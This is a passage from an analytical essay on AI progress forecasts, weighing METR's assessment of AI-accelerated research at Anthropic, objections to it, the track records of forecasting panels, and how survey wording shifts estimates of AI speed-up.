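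METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single reason for the change. The group also used several simple extrapolations. If progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, a superhuman researcher would arrive between July and September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.

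These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they rely heavily on data from Anthropic. If the company's benchmarks or its employees' reports exaggerate the change, several of the estimates will be too early.

The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to simulated futures in which AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In August, even the model's most aggressive version gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. The group concludes that its model was wrong and suggests several reasons, but a result this surprising is also a reason to question the measurement. For example, if METR would report such a speed-up 60% of the time when it was real and 15% of the time when it was not, the report should raise an initial estimate of 4% to about 14%, and one of 20% to 50%.

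Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first accepted METR's main findings, then came to doubt the conclusions people drew from them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. According to a model Tadepalli cites, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Everything else would then account for the remaining factor of about 1.5 in METR's 1.9.

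This objection is plausible because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. It weakens the case for a feedback loop that can run on a fixed supply of chips, though the recent progress is still real.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which had fallen behind its rivals and then released models that scored very well on benchmarks. If AI assistance now determined which company led, a company with weaker internal models should have found it hard to catch up. But Google has a lot of computing power, and DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind those of its rivals.

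The strongest objection is to the second half of the forecast, that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that outperforms lawyers, managers and doctors. METR studied progress in AI research, so its findings provide little evidence about this step. Those other jobs may require data that a developer can't produce in its own data centers. A reader could accept the group's date for automated research and still expect automating most other work to take much longer.

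In a post on the reaction to METR's report, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who built Forethought's simulations of the feedback loop, takes the assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then explode. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop later.

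### Panels, polls and the wording of questions

Forecasting panels have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and a better guess would have been that anything they expected in six months would take six to 18. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

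The same group of forecasters can also overestimate progress on one question and underestimate it on another. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, so people were evidently willing to pay for AI that scored lower than forecast.

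When AI agents will match human researchers and how fast progress will then be are separate questions. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, starts from the possibility that agents might match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects "in under a decade", and cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Forecasters who agree on one question can disagree on the other. In February 2026, for instance, Kokotajlo expected the step from full coding automation to superintelligence to take about one year, and Lifland expected about two.

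The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. Anthropic's staff reported the 12-fold speed-up in October 2026 in informal Slack polls, answered with emoji. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power.

Tadepalli converts these answers into the same unit. Researchers who work side by side duplicate some of each other's work, so Tadepalli assumes that making everyone s times as fast is worth about as much as having s² times as many people. If a team would give up 40% of its staff to keep AI, then AI is worth as much to it as having 1.67 times as many people, which implies a speedup of about 1.3 times, the square root of 1.67. By the same rule, if AI made everyone seven times as fast, the company should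 be more willing to lose 98% of its researchers than to lose AI, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe.

The 1.3 figure is probably too low for AI's total contribution, since it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. People may also find it hard to imagine losing colleagues, or may value them for more than their output. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is a good reason not to base a forecast on a single poll.

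### Errors in both directions

Even a careful forecast can go out of date within two months. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could solve 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. METR estimated that each of those tasks would take a person more than eight hours. By March 5, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours.

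METR's November estimate of about 40 hours falls between the two forecasts. At the current doubling time, the January forecast was nearly three months too slow and the March forecast was about five months too fast. Both errors are approximate, because METR's estimate could be off by a factor of two or more.

Forecasts underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. Cotra had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), written after AI had proved dozens of theorems, revisits that forecast and finds the result more ambiguous than it first seemed. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (2025) argued against extrapolating METR's trend, but its author later added a note: "It looks like I was wrong!"

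Some forecasters in 2025 moved their dates later just before progress sped up. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) called it unlikely that agents would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. If the length of tasks agents can do keeps doubling at its current rate, they will reach that level around March 2028, so the forecast may turn out right by only a few months.

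The timelines in the most ambitious forecasts about work look too short. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this to include AI able to automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, and proposes calling the prediction clearly false if it hasn't come true by July 2027. Leading models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, so agents would have to improve very quickly in the next few months for the prediction to come true.

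Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts have a mixed record so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the major ones as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

Forecasters have done worse on politics than on technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that models would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then work as agents, but most of the predictions about politics and culture failed. Government and court decisions are usually harder to extrapolate than benchmark scores, which often follow a smooth curve.

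### How far to trust the present forecasts

In recent years, people who extended technical trends have forecast better than people who expected those trends to stop. The better forecasts of test results a year or so ahead were usually off by months. Forecasts of what agents would do at work without supervision have more often been too early, so a prediction that agents will soon reach a long time horizon is more credible than a prediction that they will soon replace most office workers.

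Forecasters also tend to overreact to the latest evidence. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later after a slow 2025, then much earlier after one report in November 2026. Readers can correct for this by applying past errors to the current dates. The group now expects a superhuman researcher in November 2027. If progress again runs at 65% of the predicted pace, that would slip to about May 2028, and at half the predicted pace it would slip to November 2028.

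That correction works only for the period before AI can do research without people. No company has reached that stage, so nobody has a track record of predicting how fast progress will go afterwards. In *AI 2027*, the pace of algorithmic progress rises from four times normal to 50 times normal in six months. The scenario's accuracy about 2025 is only weak evidence for that acceleration.
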